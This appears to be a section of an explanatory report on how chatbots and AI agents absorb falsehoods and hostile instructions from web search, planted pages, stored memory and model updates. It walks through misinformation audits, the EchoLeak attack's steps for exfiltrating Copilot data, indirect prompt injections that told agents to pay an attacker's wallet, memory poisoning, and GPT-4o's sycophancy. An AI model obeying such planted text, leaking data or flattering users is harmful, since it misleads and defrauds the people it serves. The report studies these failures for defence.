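NewsGuard's latest rounds are less informative than its earlier ones. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* reported a false-answer rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots. The public page for the May 2026 round names the same chatbots but gives no rate.

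### Whether web search caused the change

NewsGuard attributes the rise to web search, saying that chatbots used to cite their cutoffs or decline sensitive questions but now draw on a web that propagandists have polluted. The explanation is plausible, but the audits can't confirm it because several things changed at once. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers gave chatbots web access and also updated them to decline fewer prompts. A chatbot that answers more questions will usually give more right answers and more wrong ones, with or without search. Between the two August audits, non-answers fell by 31 points, while false answers rose by 17 and rebuttals by 14. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges that its broader failure rate, which counts both false answers and non-answers, fell from 49% to 35%.

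Changes in individual chatbots' results don't match when they gained web search either. Perplexity was already built around web search in 2024. According to The Decoder, it rebutted every false claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of them a year later. Claude gained web search between the two audits, and its rate stayed at 10%. With only 30 prompts per chatbot, Claude's 10% is three answers, and Gemini's rise from 7% to 17% is from two answers to five.

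Individual answers give better evidence that search can supply a falsehood. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked the ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He had not, but six repeated the claim as fact, and Perplexity cited social media posts in support. The claim had come from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Blocking those sites would not have been enough, because Copilot had stopped quoting them directly in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

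Timing probably matters as well. In its June 2025 report, NewsGuard observed that false claims about fast-moving events can spread before a chatbot can find accurate reporting. This helps to reconcile the audits with the experiments by Walters and colleagues, in which search greatly improved answers about changed facts. They asked about facts that reliable pages already recorded, while NewsGuard selects claims that have many false pages about them. The hospital's revised dose is usually more like the facts in the experiments, because the medical body publishes the guideline before anyone asks about it.

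None of NewsGuard's published rounds compared the same model on the same claims with search on and off. One later audit suggests source quality may matter more than whether a system searches. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, asked three voice assistants to produce false claims as audio. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, but Amazon's Alexa+ never did. The auditors attribute Alexa+'s result to its access to accurate news sources. Its developers may also have trained it to refuse such requests, and the audit doesn't separate the two explanations.

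### Comparisons with search engines and official dates

A chatbot that searches should also be compared with what its user would otherwise do, which is often to search the web directly. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on such a comparison for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, and used no malign prompts. In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access and to four search engines.

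The chatbots rebutted the false narratives about three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines. Google's summaries rebutted most of the narratives, but Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to.

The comparison is rough. NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood, so one good link was enough to pass. That rule favours the search engines, which makes the chatbots' lead more convincing. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers marked as failures still contained useful context. In one such answer, Meta AI presented an invented magazine report as real and stated only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

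Poor sources did appear to cause some errors. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. NPR also reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack and colleagues that found more errors where questionable sources were common and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once the articles enter its training data. Published corrections therefore help both retrieval and training.

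Another audit is closer to the nurse's question because it tested practical information that has an official answer. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that the political consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for a nonprofit organisation, asked seven chatbots real voters' questions. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The published figures don't distinguish between outdated answers that came from a model's weights and those that came from old pages found by a search, so they show only that widely used assistants still give outdated answers.

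Commercial chatbots may be sensitive to small flaws in a question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a real-time audit of six chatbots, describes large differences in accuracy between regions and "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

Citations don't solve the problem of source quality, because users may not know who runs a cited site. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit published in September 2026. Of 168 answers about elections, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. This figure measures citations of partisan sites rather than repeated falsehoods, so it can't be added to the earlier series.

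### Text planted for chatbots to find

The Pravda network publishes enough articles that it could affect training as well as search. NewsGuard says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 promoting 207 false claims, or about 17,000 per claim. That is a little under half the 40,000 documents per claim in the fine-tuning experiment by Slocum and colleagues. The comparison is loose because developers filter and deduplicate web text, many of the articles may be near copies, and other training text contradicts them.

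Governments other than Russia's have paid for similar work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, relying on reporting by *The Guardian*, describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built the site with Israeli government money to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The article warns that such text ends up in training data, where its source disappears, but this happens only if a developer later collects the pages. The article does not measure whether any chatbot's answers changed.

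Some attackers want money. In a campaign described in September 2026, attackers planted false support contacts on the web. This kind of attack succeeds when a user believes the chatbot's answer and gets in touch with a false contact. It needs no hidden command and no access to the chatbot's tools.

Other pages do contain commands. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In both, the attackers pushed their pages up the search rankings, then hid instructions from human readers by positioning the text off the screen or placing it in structured data meant for machines.

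The first page imitated the documentation of a programming library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The second imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.

Zscaler tested its own agent on these pages with 26 models, and four of them made the fraudulent payment. On the second page, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. This supports giving the hospital's assistant the approved guideline alongside anything it finds on the web.

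The pages were real, but the payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, and the report identifies no victims. The campaigns are good evidence that criminals now write pages to target AI agents, but much weaker evidence of how often those pages make money.

### EchoLeak

Public web pages are not the only text that strangers can put in front of an assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by retrieving a company's own emails, files and messages, and anyone can add to that collection by sending an email. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw that exploited this, which it named EchoLeak. The attack worked in several steps:

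1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if they were meant for the employee, which helped them past Microsoft's injection filter.
2. The employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could retrieve the email together with confidential files.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and copied confidential text from its context into the web address of an image, written in a form of link that Microsoft's safeguards did not remove.
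4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. The request passed through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted, and it carried the confidential text to the attacker.

The attacker also had to get the email retrieved, which is the first of the two conditions Zou and colleagues identified for planted falsehoods to work. Aim Security suggested writing a long email with sections on many subjects, so that at least one would match whatever the employee asked.

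Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw as critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak demonstrated a weakness in a widely used product, but no theft is known. It is stronger evidence than most laboratory attacks because it had to get past each of the real product's filters. It also shows why limits outside the model are useful. If the software had refused to load images from outside addresses, including through trusted services, the text the attacker wanted would have stayed on the employee's screen even though the model had obeyed the attacker.

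### How stored memory makes one reading last

A planted page normally affects an answer only while it is in the context. Many assistants now also keep a memory, a store of notes about the user or the task that the software adds to the context of later conversations. This is a form of retrieval from a collection that the model helps to write. If the model writes a planted claim into this store, the claim can return without its source long after the page has left the context.

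TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption, where hidden text near the bottom says that a certain company is the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a useful fact and recommends the company a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this weakness in a real product. He showed that untrusted content could plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac application, which then sent the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI closed that route in an update.

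Memory also lets small risks build up. Suppose that each session has an independent probability p of meeting a planted page, and that the assistant always saves the claim when it does. The probability that the claim is in memory after n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant without memory has a 1% chance of being affected by a false claim in any one session, an assistant with memory has a 39% chance, after 50 sessions, of carrying the claim into every later session. Real assistants save only some of what they read, which lowers the figure, but the probability still grows with use.

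An attacker may not need a web page to plant false records. TechRadar reports that MINJA, an academic attack presented in 2025, did so by sending ordinary queries to an agent. More than 95% of its attempts to insert a record succeeded, and more than 70% of the attacks then worked. A later paper on agents that handle health records points out that these rates came from idealised conditions.

Forcepoint recommends storing each memory with its source, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score that rises when the memory contains phrases such as "from now on" or mentions unfamiliar companies. When a new memory contradicts an old one, the software should ask the user before replacing it. For the hospital, it might be safer to keep doses out of memory and look them up each time. Otherwise the assistant could keep using a remembered 40 mg limit after staff had corrected the index.

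### A flattering model and an extremist one

Two cases from 2025 concern character instead of facts. In both, the company published its own explanation.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users quickly noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

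The update changed the model's weights and combined several improvements meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought that each had looked beneficial on its own but that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. It focused on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour answers that agree with the user. This reward may have weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

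The tests before release had missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update. The model had passed its safety tests even though its character had got worse. The update combined fresher data with other changes, and OpenAI didn't publish a test of the data alone, so the case is not evidence that new knowledge caused the problem.

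The second case involved Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. Its developer, xAI, blamed an update to the software that prepares Grok's input and said the underlying model had not changed. For about 16 hours, outdated code added instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. When users' posts contained extremist views, Grok echoed and reinforced them. The company removed the code and apologised.

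The Grok incident resembles retrieval in that posts written by strangers entered the context and changed what the model said. The posts had this effect partly because the developer had instructed Grok to match their tone. A hospital could make a milder version of the same mistake by telling its assistant to match the style of the patient messages it retrieves.

Neither case was a pure knowledge update, but together they show that changing a model's weights or its context can alter a public chatbot's character within days, which fits the experiments on value stability. To fix the problem, OpenAI had to withdraw its whole update, including whatever was good in it, while xAI could delete a few lines. Both explanations come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in presenting the cause as narrow and already fixed. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment but did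 not publish the results.

### Failures that nobody sees

The public record contains more failures of chatbots that search the web than of privately fine-tuned models. This doesn't show that search is more dangerous. The number of reported incidents depends on three quantities:

reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures that become public

The number of publicly recorded incidents is known, but the total number of failures and the share that become public are not. Suppose web search and private fine-tuning each caused 1,000 failures in a year. If 2% of the search failures and 0.1% of the fine-tuning failures became public, the record would show 20 incidents for search and one for fine-tuning.

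Failures in public chatbots are probably much more visible than failures in models that companies fine-tune for their own staff. Millions of people use public chatbots, and anyone can post a screenshot of a bad reply. Few outsiders can test a company's internal model, and the company has little reason to announce that the model has started to help with harmful requests. The staff may not notice either, since they rarely make such requests. Failures are just as hard to see in an assistant with a long manual in its prompt. The lack of well-known incidents with fine-tuning and long prompts is therefore weak evidence that these methods are safe.

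Lists of incidents also mix different kinds of event. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. Its machine-written entry *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025) records NewsGuard's audit as an incident, although no particular user was misled. Comparing update methods by counting the monitor's entries would partly measure how often journalists and auditors had looked at each method.

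Publicity can also change the systems. After NPR gave Microsoft the questions that Bing's search summaries had failed on, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Repeating the test would show an improvement, but not whether Bing had become better at similar questions that NPR had never asked.

The hospital can obtain for itself the count that public records lack. If it logs every dose question, staff can check a random sample of the answers against the approved guidelines. Finding no errors in 300 answers would still not prove that the error rate is zero. The highest rate reasonably consistent with that result is the p for which

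(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 1%. Planted text might affect far fewer answers than that, so the sample would need to be larger, or staff would have to look specifically at answers that drew on newly added documents.
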